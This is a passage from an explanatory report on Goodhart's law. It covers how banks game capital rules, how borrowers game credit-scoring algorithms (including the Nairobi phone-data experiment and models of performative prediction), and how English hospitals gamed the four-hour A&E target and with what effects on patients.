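This protection is much weaker if the risk-based requirement comes from a lenient model. If the bank's model gives its loans a risk weight of 40 per cent, the bank could hold about 940 of loans on 30 of capital, when the standard weights would require 75. An output floor reduces this room for gaming and restores most of the protection, because the bank would need more than 30 of capital once its loans passed about 517.

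However, the output floor relies on the standard weights, which can also be wrong. Government bonds count as free of credit risk, but they lose value when interest rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after losses on long-term bonds with little or no credit risk alarmed its depositors. The leverage ratio at least requires some capital for such bonds.

Banks can also manipulate the leverage ratio by shrinking their balance sheets on the day they report, a practice known as window-dressing. A bank with capital of 30 and assets of 1,300 has a ratio of 2.3 per cent. If it sells 300 of assets on the last day of the quarter, under an agreement to buy them back a few days later, it reports 3 per cent. According to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, Lehman Brothers temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of its second quarter of 2008.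 It did so to make investors and rating agencies think it had less debt.

Regulators have long known about window-dressing. Haldane and Madouros mention that in 1869 the United States began to ask its nationally chartered banks for reports on surprise dates. Another remedy is to divide capital by average assets, as the basic American leverage ratio does. If the bank above had assets of 1,300 for 85 days of a 90-day quarter and 1,000 for the other five, its average would be 1,283 and its ratio would still be 2.3 per cent.

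### The rules in late 2026

The Basel Committee added the output floor of 72.5 per cent to Basel III in 2017. The European Union began phasing it in at 50 per cent in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027.

American regulators proposed a similar floor in 2023. It would have added a third calculation for large banks that already had to do two, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). In March 2026 the regulators replaced that plan with a proposal to abolish banks' own models for credit risk. The OCC, which regulates national banks, explains in its bulletin *Regulatory Capital* (2026) that the largest banks currently calculate their requirement both with standard weights and with the model-based approach, and must meet the stricter result. Under the proposal they would do one calculation, with weights set by regulators.

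The new weights would be more detailed than Basel I's. They would depend, for example, on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the property and on whether a household had repaid its debts on time. The rule would still be complicated, but a bank could no longer lower its requirement by lowering its own estimate of how many borrowers will default.

The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would keep models for trading risks, with a standard method as a fallback, but would change what the models calculate. The existing measure, value at risk, is the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 per cent. Suppose that over 200 days a position loses 100 once and 1 on each of its next four worst days. Its value at risk at 1 per cent is 1, because it loses more than that on only one day in 200. The replacement, expected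 shortfall, is the average loss over the worst days. Over the worst five it is (100 + 4) ÷ 5 = 20.8. Expected shortfall makes it harder for a trader to keep the measure low by taking positions with rare but large losses.

The proposal has no output floor for trading models. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* points out that this departs from the international standard and that other countries may respond by relaxing their own rules.

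The largest American banking groups used to need a leverage ratio of 5 per cent, and their deposit-taking banks needed 6 per cent to count as well capitalised. Since 1 April 2026 the minimum for a group has been 3 per cent plus half of its surcharge, the extra risk-based capital that regulators require of banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. A group with a surcharge of 2.5 per cent therefore needs 4.25 per cent. The requirement for the deposit-taking banks is now at most 4 per cent.

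Federal Reserve staff estimated that this change would lower the groups' capital requirements by $13 billion, or less than 2 per cent, and those of their deposit-taking banks by $219 billion. Almost all of the $219 billion would have to stay within the groups, because the groups must meet their own requirements. The staff acknowledged that banks might use the change to borrow more against assets that have a risk weight of zero but are not entirely safe.

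The Federal Reserve's governors disagreed about the change. FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* reports that Lisa Cook voted against it because of the reduction at insured banks. Stephen Miran wanted to go further and leave US government bonds and deposits at the central bank out of the ratio. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by October Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, was saying that banks had used the additional room to hold more government bonds. The argument about incentives predicts this increase, but government bond holdings also depend on interest rates and government borrowing.

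The March proposals also address window-dressing. Regulators now calculate a bank's surcharge partly from year-end figures, which banks can reduce temporarily. The proposals would replace several of these figures with averages of daily or monthly values. The surcharge would also rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, staying just below a threshold would then save $1 billion of capital instead of $5 billion, so the bank would have less reason to try. Part of the calculation would adjust automatically for inflation and economic growth, so regulators would not have to remember to revise it.

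On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules before the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

Small American banks can opt for a leverage ratio instead of risk weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* describes a proposal of December 2025 to lower this ratio from 9 to 8 per cent for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and regulators finalised changes to the ratio in April 2026. Haldane and Madouros found the leverage ratio less informative for small banks. But at 8 per cent a bank with assets of 1,000 needs 80 of capital, as much as the standard risk weights would require if all its assets were company loans. Swapping bonds for such loans therefore cannot leave it below the standard requirement. If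 it holds only government bonds, though, it may need far more capital than the risk weights would require.

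## Scoring algorithms that people learn to game

Lenders usually calculate a credit score by multiplying features of the applicant, such as income or past repayments, by weights estimated from earlier customers' records and adding up the results. Applicants who discover which features count can change them to look less risky. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to test an African phone-based lender for several months. Once he understood its algorithm, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

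It isn't obvious whether gaming of this kind is a reason to prefer simple rules or complex ones. When a score is based on one feature, everybody knows exactly what to fake. Using forty features makes the score harder to learn, but it also gives people more things to try.

### How far people push a score

Nearly fifty years after Goodhart made his remark in Sydney, he and Hennessy modelled it mathematically in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They assume that a lender estimates its scoring weights from records that date from before anyone had a reason to game the score, and then publishes the weights.

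Take one feature with a weight, or slope, of b. An applicant who raises the feature by an amount a adds b × a to her score. Faking costs her time or money, and the cost grows with the square of the change, so

net gain = b × a − (c ÷ 2) × a²

where c is larger for features that are harder to fake. Each further unit of change adds b to her score and costs her c × a. She stops when the two are equal, which gives

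change in the feature = b ÷ c

inflation of the score = b × (b ÷ c) = b² ÷ c

If c is 4 and the slope is 2, she raises the feature by 0.5, which inflates her score by 1. With a slope of 1, she raises it by 0.25, which inflates her score by 0.25. Halving the slope cuts the inflation to a quarter because she fakes half as much and each unit of faking adds half as much to her score.

Ridge regression is a standard statistical technique designed to reduce variance. It looks for weights that fit the data while keeping the sum of their squares small. If every feature has the same c, the total inflation is that sum divided by c, so ridge regression also limits gaming.

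A related technique, the lasso, limits the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model. Hennessy and Goodhart show that this is the right sum to limit only when everyone can easily change a feature by up to one unit but nobody can practically change it further. People then fake a feature by the full unit even if its weight is small, so each feature inflates the score by the absolute size of its weight.

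Shrinking the weights also makes the score less sensitive to real differences between applicants. It is unnecessary in the simplest version of the model, where c is the same for everyone. A slope of 2 then inflates every score by 1, so the lender can keep the slope, subtract 1 from every score, and predict as well as it did on clean data.

The applicants are still worse off. Each spends (4 ÷ 2) × 0.5² = 0.5 on faking and gains nothing, because the lender has allowed for it. An applicant who stopped faking while the others continued would score 1 too low. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that a lender who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste, and so shrinks the weights less than would be best for everyone.

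Subtracting a constant stops working when some people are better at gaming than others. Suppose c is 4 for half of the applicants and 40 for the rest. With a slope of 2, their scores rise by 1 and 0.1 respectively. If the lender subtracts the average rise of 0.55, the first group still scores 0.45 too high and the second 0.45 too low. A slope of 1 reduces these errors to about 0.11, so the lender now has a good reason to shrink the slope, though not to zero. *Incentive-Compatible Prediction* (Ball, 2019) similarly finds that, when a score uses many features, the best score puts less weight on those where people's ability to game varies.

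### One measure or many

By the same formula, a rule with a single measure can be the easiest to game. Suppose four features are equally informative, and the lender could put a weight of 2 on one of them or 0.5 on each. With c at 4, the single weight inflates the score by 2² ÷ 4 = 1. The four smaller weights each inflate it by 0.5² ÷ 4 = 0.0625, or 0.25 in total. Both rules are equally sensitive to real differences that show up in all four features.

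Averaging different models helps for the same reason. If one model puts a weight of 2 on the first feature and another puts a weight of 2 on the second, their average puts 1 on each. Inflation and the amount people waste on faking both fall from 1 to 0.5. Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging two such models can at most halve these amounts, and that it does so when the models have no features in common.

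These results depend on how people game. The table gives the inflation of the score in three cases.

| How people game | Weight of 2 on one feature | Weight of 0.5 on each of four |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature takes separate effort, c = 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One action raises all four features equally, c = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Faking is almost free up to one unit, then impossible | 2 | 2 |

Features built from data on behaviour often overlap, so one action can change several of them. Someone who sends a hundred extra text messages on a Tuesday evening raises her total texts, her weekday texts and her evening texts together. A model can have dozens of features like these and be no harder to game than a model with one. Adding features makes a score harder to game only if each one takes separate effort to fake, and every added feature also brings its own estimation error.

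The form of the rule matters as well as the number of features. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* concludes that a linear rule, which adds up weighted features, offers the best worst-case guarantee when the decision-maker knows only some of the ways people can game it. A rule with a sharp step can give a large reward to anyone who finds an easy way over the step. A linear rule gives the same reward for each unit of change, so a small trick earns a small reward. A linear rule is simple in form, but it can have many inputs.

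### When shrinking and dropping both fail

Ridge regression and the lasso weight features by how well they predict in the clean data, without accounting for how easily people can fake them. Björkegren and colleagues simulate a case with two features, whose weights in the clean data are 1.4 and 1. The feature with the larger weight is eight times easier to fake. As its penalty rises, the lasso drops the weaker predictor first and keeps the one that people will game.

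An alternative is to remove the features that look easiest to fake. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated this too, the rules became harder to game but lost useful information, and some had no features left that predicted the outcome. A feature that is easy to fake can therefore still deserve a small weight.

Shrinking a feature's slope can also be the wrong response when people face a yes-or-no choice about gaming it. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study borrowers who can either raise a feature by a fixed amount or leave it alone, at a cost that differs from person to person. If the feature predicts repayment only weakly, the lender should shrink its slope to discourage gaming. If it predicts repayment strongly, the lender may do better with a slope steeper than the true one. Everybody then raises the feature by the same amount, so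 the lender can restore the score's accuracy by subtracting a constant, but the resources wasted on gaming are at their maximum.

They also show that a useful feature can't have a slope of zero in any model that stays the same when the lender re-estimates it. If the slope were zero, nobody would fake the feature, so the next data would be clean and the lender would find that the feature predicts repayment.

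Hennessy and Goodhart consider a case where the cost of faking a figure depends on the size of the change relative to the true figure. This may be so in company accounts, where a large firm can hide a million more easily than a small one. People then change the figure by b ÷ c times its true value, where b is the slope the lender publishes and c sets the cost of faking. If b is 2 and c is 4, everyone overstates by half, so the score rises by 3 instead of 2 for each unit of the true figure. The lender can correct for this by publishing a slope of about 1.46, which becomes 2 once people have faked their figures.

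Suppose the feature is debt, which lowers the score, and the lender wants to subtract 2 for each unit. If it publishes a penalty of 2, people hide half of their debt and the effective penalty is 1. If it publishes 3, they hide three-quarters and the effective penalty falls to 0.75. The effective penalty can't exceed 1, whatever the lender publishes. To reach 2, the lender would have to make debt harder to hide, for example by checking with other lenders, which changes c rather than the formula.

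### An experiment with phone users in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a lender can allow for gaming in advance. They first reported the study in 2018. An early version was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and the later title replaced "proof" with "robust", which describes the results better.

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 Kenyan adults who owned smartphones. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made and how often they charged the battery. It resembled the apps of phone-based lenders, from which 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them, such as whether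 they had a high income.

Participants received a new challenge each week. Weekly payments ranged from 50 to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $0.50 to $10), though the maximum was 250 shillings until October 2019 (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix). In some weeks people earned a flat amount whatever they did, which let the researchers observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a random amount for one type of behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call.

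The researchers used these offers to estimate c for each behaviour, and got 0.035 cents per squared action for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. By the formula above, a reward of one cent per action would produce 1 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

The researchers then built two kinds of rule. The ordinary rule used the lasso and assumed that people would go on behaving normally. For the manipulation-aware rule, a computer worked out how people would respond to each candidate set of weights and measured how well the resulting scores matched the truth. Hennessy and Goodhart recommend the same procedure. Both rules were simple to apply because neither used more than three features, but designing the manipulation-aware rule took a much more elaborate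 model.

For income, the ordinary rule started at about 301 shillings, added 0.63 for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and took off 0.40 for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule still added 0.54 for each call made, but it cut the penalty for sending a text to 0.11 and ignored texts received. It also took off 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, a number people found harder to change.

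In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had, for example, a high income or a high intelligence test score. The researchers randomly varied which rule set the payment and whether people could see it. Those who could see it received the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders. The table shows the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true characteristics, averaged over all the characteristics.

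| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent and the manipulation-aware rule's error by 11 per cent. A lender that switched from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed manipulation-aware one would see its error rise by 9 per cent. When both rules were disclosed, the manipulation-aware one was significantly more accurate, but the small difference between the secret rules could be due to chance. For income alone, neither difference was statistically significant.

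The rules were weak predictors even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so using it reduced the typical error by little more than 1 per cent compared with a flat payment to everyone. The researchers expected gaming to raise the error of the disclosed ordinary rule by 3.6 per cent. A flat payment, which nobody can game, would therefore have been more accurate for income than the ordinary rule and about as accurate as the manipulation-aware one. A real lender would want much better predictors before it had a reason to prefer either rule to a flat payment.

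The manipulation-aware rule also relies on assumptions. The researchers had to choose how much people's gaming ability varied beyond what they could explain. When they assumed no such variation, their model predicted a disclosed rule's performance no better than if they had assumed that nobody would game, and when they assumed far too much, it predicted worse. The estimates of c came from weeks of paid experiments, which few companies would run, but cruder estimates may be good enough. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates, yet in simulations they made the income rule considerably more accurate and barely harmed the intelligence rule.

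### The case for secrecy

Averaged over all the characteristics, both rules in the experiment did better when they were secret. When participants knew only which characteristic the app rewarded, their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction for 39 per cent of the features in the rules, which is worse than chance. When they could see the rule, the figure was 75 per cent.

Secrecy may not last, however. The participants had a week to work with and a few dollars at stake, while the man with 30 SIM cards had months and $30,000. Ordinary customers learn too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile accounts. A lender that relies on secrecy may get no warning before its score stops working, because it has never seen how people behave once they know the rule.

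Regulations also limit how secret organisations can keep their scoring algorithms. The European Union's data protection regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. Regulators similarly demand that credit-scoring companies explain how each feature affects a score.

Secrecy also prevents useful responses. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of an exam, which may lead students to study and learn more. If a lender rewards people for paying their bills on time, and paying on time makes them more reliable borrowers, the lender should want them to know about the reward. The paper's model leaves such features out, and so does Hennessy and Goodhart's, in which faking never changes the outcome.

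A company can try to make its scoring hard to predict without hiding everything, for instance by varying the weights at random, but this may discourage gaming less than it seems. Suppose the weight on a feature is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and c is 4. Someone who cares only about her average gain will treat the weight as 2 and raise the feature by 0.5, as she would if she knew it was 2. Random weights discourage only people who dislike risk.

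Ball proposes hiding the data from the lender instead of hiding the rule from applicants. An intermediary sees the features and gives the lender only a score. A lender that saw the features would be tempted to give the easily faked ones more weight whenever they looked informative, and applicants would expect this and fake them. With only the score, the lender can't reweight the features, so applicants fake less and, in Ball's model, the lender's predictions are more accurate than if it had seen everything.

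Complexity can also act as secrecy. The researchers in Nairobi found in focus groups that people struggled with decimals, so they rounded the weights and wrote "3 shillings per 10 texts" instead of 0.3 per text. Nobody could explain a rule with 1,000 features that simply, even if the company published every weight. People would have to learn it by trial and error, which protects the score for a while but leaves honest applicants as uninformed as dishonest ones.

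### Repeated retraining

Many companies keep retraining their algorithms, estimating the weights again from recent data each time, instead of modelling gaming or relying on secrecy alone. Retraining automates what managers do when they revise a measure that people have gamed.

When a model is retrained, the previous model has already influenced the new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Gaming is a special case of performativity. Unlike Hennessy and Goodhart's work, performative prediction doesn't model what people want, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains. It assumes only that people's behaviour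 changes smoothly as the model changes.

Suppose a lender offers larger loans to customers whose savings exceed a threshold, and each month resets the threshold to last month's average balance. Some customers save more to reach it, so that

average balance = 10 + 0.5 × threshold

If the threshold starts at zero, the average balance is 10, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and it approaches 20, with the remaining distance halving every month. At a threshold of 20, resetting changes nothing because the average balance is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

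If customers respond more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5, the sequence is 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keeps growing. With −1, as when people avoid a road because an app predicts it will be busy, the sequence keeps alternating between 10 and 0.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for models with many weights. In the notation of a later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining settles at a single stable point if

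ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the least that the formula penalising errors curves, and β is how quickly that formula's slope can change. For squared errors, as in the savings example, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1 for the theorem to apply. If the theorem's conditions fail, retraining may never settle.

A stable point doesn't always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). A forecast of 0.75 is stable because it makes the chance exactly 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 makes the chance only 0.77, but its error is lower, at 0.183, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

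A more accurate forecast may not be a more desirable one. If a bank charged doubtful customers very high interest, its default forecasts might improve because the charges pushed more of those customers into default. Accuracy is itself a proxy measure, and a model that influences outcomes can become more accurate by making those outcomes worse.

Gaming can produce the same swings as in the road example. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, half the people found gaming ten times as easy as the other half did. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on clean data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the gamed data removed almost all the weight from the feature that people had faked, and the error fell to 1,491. People then stopped faking that feature, so it looked informative again, and the next round of retraining restored its weight. The error rose to 4,215.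 The rule was still swinging after a thousand rounds, while the manipulation-aware rule had an error of about 7.

Retraining on the data from every earlier round dampens the swings. When Björkegren and colleagues did this in the 2020 version of the simulation, which used somewhat different numbers, the error after 100 rounds was within 9 per cent of the manipulation-aware rule's. But a lender that had to publish 100 bad rules first might fail before then. In simulations based on the Nairobi data, retraining caught up after about four rounds and then got worse again.

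*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers cases where people respond too strongly for the theorem to apply. A single stable model may then not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute, so the paper extends the idea of stability to a mixture of several models.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that shrinkage can make retraining settle however strong the response is. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently, so that

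minutes watched = quality + 1.2 × prediction

Without shrinkage, the predictions grow forever. If the site divides each new estimate by 1.5, as a ridge-style penalty does, the response becomes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 and the predictions settle as the model is retrained. A video with a quality of 10 ends up with a prediction of 33 minutes, and one with a quality of 5 ends up with 17. People actually watch them for 50 and 25 minutes, so both predictions are too low, but they rank the videos correctly by quality.

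This works because both videos have the same response of 1.2. If the better video has a response of only 0.5, perhaps because fewer people click on its title, its prediction settles at 10 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) = 10, below the worse video's 17. Retraining then settles on the wrong ranking, and a company that checked only whether its model had stopped changing would not notice the error.

Hardt also shows how to measure the response from three successive models, by dividing the second change by the first. The lender's thresholds of 10, 22 and 36.4 rise by 12 and then 14.4, which gives 14.4 ÷ 12 = 1.2. Because this ratio is above 1, the lender could tell after two rounds of retraining that its threshold would never settle, and could stop retraining. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If wages also rose that month, part of the second increase would be due to that, and the lender would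 overestimate how strongly customers respond to its threshold.

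## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

A lender soon finds out when people game its score because it loses money, but a government may not find out when hospitals game a target, since the hospitals supply the figures and any harm falls on patients. England has had a four-hour target for its accident and emergency (A&E) departments since 2004. Hospitals gamed it from the start, but it probably still saved lives.

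Under the four-hour target, A&E staff should admit, transfer or discharge each patient within four hours of arrival, regardless of how ill the patient is. The government announced the target in 2000 and at first required hospitals to meet it for 98 per cent of patients. In November 2010 it lowered the threshold to 95 per cent.

### Stars, sackings and fines

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the early regime as "targets and terror". From 2001 the Department of Health published star ratings for NHS trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, with a few key targets counting most. Managers of trusts with poor scores faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal.

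Hospitals later faced fines for missing the target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) report in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that in 2011–12 a hospital earned an average of $140 for treating a patient, but in any week when it missed the 95 per cent target it paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed over four hours. A hospital with 1,000 patients a week would therefore pay nothing if 50 of them stayed over four hours and about $15,300 if 51 did.

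Under the early regime, the share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were coming. Planned operations had their own waiting-time targets, and waits for them can be compared with those in the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments published no star ratings. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year for admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked in England.

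### How hospitals gamed it

The number of patients leaving A&E peaked just before four hours, much as staff with a quota tend to finish just above it. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department was confident it could deal with them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which someone died.

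Hospitals had a separate target to give every patient who needed admission a bed within 12 hours. Some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

Patients also reported longer stays than the hospitals recorded. In 2004–05 the official figure for stays under four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported a stay that short. People may misjudge how long they stayed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap. Bevan and Hood complain that nobody audited the figures systematically, and suspect that the government preferred not to check them.

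False records seem to have been rare by 2011, however. If staff often wrote 3 hours 59 minutes for a patient who left at 4 hours 10, some final digits would turn up too often in the recorded times. Gruber and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that staff had miscoded less than 1 per cent of records. They also found that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by under two percentage points in 2011–12, which is hard to explain if those hospitals were willing to invent figures.

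Most of the peak before four hours therefore consisted of patients who really had left. A patient who left after 3 hours 55 minutes instead of five hours may have been treated faster, or staff may have moved her to a ward just to meet the target.

### What happened to the patients

No systematic records of waits exist from before 2004, and the target applied to every hospital in England at once, so Gruber and colleagues could not compare waits with and without the target. They instead used bunching, a method economists developed to study how people adjust their incomes around tax thresholds. It uses the data on either side of a threshold to estimate what would have happened without it.

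The researchers took all usable records from 184 major departments between April 2011 and March 2013 and counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They fitted a smooth curve to the intervals before three hours and after six hours and forty minutes, then extended it across the gap. They chose the upper limit of the gap by moving it until the surplus of patients just before four hours matched the shortfall afterwards, because the extra patients leaving early would otherwise have left later. The curve was a polynomial of degree 10, which could badly overfit a small dataset, but the results held up when they tried other degrees.

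The target cut the average stay by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes for those in the gap. Patients who would have stayed beyond four hours without the target, but left before then, had stays 59 minutes shorter on average.

Working out what the target did to treatment is harder. Patients who stay long tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to an earlier departure makes the group leaving before four hours look sicker even if nobody's treatment changes. Suppose that without the target 100 patients would leave in the fourth hour, 20 per cent of them to a ward, and 50 would leave later, half of them to a ward. The target brings 25 of the late group into the fourth hour. If doctors made the same decisions as before, the share admitted among those leaving in the fourth hour would be

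(100 × 20% + 25 × 50%) ÷ 125 = 26%

If the records show 30 per cent, the rise from 20 to 26 comes only from a change in who is in the group, and the remaining 4 points are the effect of the target on doctors' decisions.

With this correction, Gruber and colleagues found that the target raised the share of patients admitted by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests. The extra admissions did not lead to significantly more procedures or longer stays on the wards, so many were probably a way of getting people out of A&E in time. They still cost the government money, because hospitals receive a payment for each admission. Spending rose by about $129 per affected patient, or 5 per cent.

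Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, which is one fewer death for every 250 patients affected. After a year the reduction was only 3 per cent, because the gain had shrunk a little and many more patients had died of other conditions. The study's estimated cost of $43,000 per year of life implies about three extra survivors per thousand patients after a year (129 ÷ 0.003). British health authorities usually accept costs of up to about $42,000. The estimate assumes that the benefit lasts only one year, which raises the estimated cost, and that survivors need no further treatment, which lowers it.

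The placeholder admissions might have saved lives by accident, if patients were safer on a ward than at home. The researchers tested this by comparing 36 groups of diagnoses. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most dangerous conditions, and their death rates fell most, but their admissions did not rise more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions than on quiet days but shortened waits and reduced deaths by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. In an article for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, the researchers acknowledge that this evidence about the mechanism is not causal.

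### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The correction for sicker patients works only if the patients whom staff hurried were typical of all those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. Doctors may instead have hurried patients who were obviously going to be fine, in which case the method would count people who were never in danger as lives saved by the target.

Gruber and colleagues tested this by applying their method to things a hospital can't change, where it should find no effect. It found none on patients' age or arrival by ambulance. But the hurried patients were slightly more likely to be women, and their past hospital records suggested that they were about 4 per cent sicker than the rest. If that is the whole difference, the study understates the lives saved. Unrecorded differences could still bias the result the other way, though staff had little room to choose whom to hurry,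 because in an average hour a department had three or four patients approaching the limit and about as many doctors.

The method also assumes that the target did not affect anyone who left within three hours. That assumption would be wrong if doctors neglected new arrivals to deal with people at 3 hours 50. When many patients were close to four hours, doctors did leave newcomers waiting longer if they were likely to need three or four hours themselves. Newcomers with simpler problems did not wait longer, which supports the assumption.

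The study's data don't capture other harms. They measure time from when a patient enters the department, so they exclude time spent in an ambulance at the door. They also can't show harm to patients whose operations the hospital cancelled. The estimate covers only what would happen if the incentive were removed overnight while staffing and computer systems stayed the same. Hospitals had reorganised their departments around the target, with screens that changed colour as a patient's fourth hour approached and staff whose job was to watch the clock. The estimate excludes any benefits of those changes, as well as their cost.

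### When one strong target is worth its distortion

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If the tasks compete for her time, tying her pay more closely to the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, and a fixed salary may work better.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. A worker has ten hours. Left alone, she would spend two of them on the measured task and eight on the unmeasured one, because she finds it more interesting. Moving d hours away from that split costs her d² ÷ 2 in discomfort, so each further hour costs her about d. If the employer pays p for each measured hour, she moves until d equals p, which gives

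hours on the measured task = 2 + p

Suppose each task is worth the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hour adds the most value. The table gives the total value before subtracting pay.

| Pay per measured hour | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Value if both tasks matter equally | Value if the measured task matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4.24 | 5.66 |
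| 3 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 4.47 | 6.71 |
| 6 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4.24 | 7.07 |
| 8 | 10 hours | 0 hours | 3.16 | 6.32 |

If both tasks matter equally, some pay for the measured task helps, because the worker was neglecting it. Paying 6 wipes out the gain, and paying 8 leaves the employer worse off than paying nothing. If the measured task matters twice as much, even the highest rate is better than none. A strong target is therefore most likely to be worth the distortion it causes when people had been neglecting something important that the employer can measure.

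Emergency departments in 2002 fit that description. Nearly a quarter of patients stayed over four hours, and the delays were probably killing some of them. There is also little sign that the push for speed reduced other work in A&E, since doctors performed as many treatments per patient as before the target.

An eye department at a major hospital had a target for first appointments but none for follow-ups, so it met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. Follow-up patients already have a diagnosed condition that can get worse, while a first appointment may find nothing wrong.

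The example fixes total effort at ten hours, but hospitals can increase it. If a trust hires another doctor to meet the target, both tasks can improve, although the trust may take the money from a department without a target.

### Performance since the last success

The NHS last met the 95 per cent standard over a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports 74.9 per cent for 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8 per cent three years earlier. In the major departments, which treat the most urgent cases, the figure was 60.9 per cent.

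Since 2023 NHS England, the body that runs the service, has set lower interim goals while keeping 95 per cent as the official standard. It aimed for 76 per cent by March 2024 but reached 74.3 per cent. It then aimed for 78 per cent by March 2026 and reached 77.1 per cent, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). The current plan aims for 82 per cent, according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026), and for 85 per cent by 2028–29. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, in *NHSE's three-year healthcare plan 'offers no meaningful roadmap' to tackle long waits* (2025), criticises the plan for not explaining how hospitals would meet its goals. In November the Institute for Government judged in *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) that the government was unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the NHS.

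The number of hospital doctors rose by 34 per cent between March 2021 and March 2025, but more staff have not solved the problem because A&E can't send patients to a ward that has no room. A&E staff don't control how full the wards are or when ward patients go home. In 2025–26, 92 per cent of beds were full, above the 85 per cent that the Royal College considers safe. In April 2026, people who were well enough to go home accounted for almost 15 per cent of bed use.

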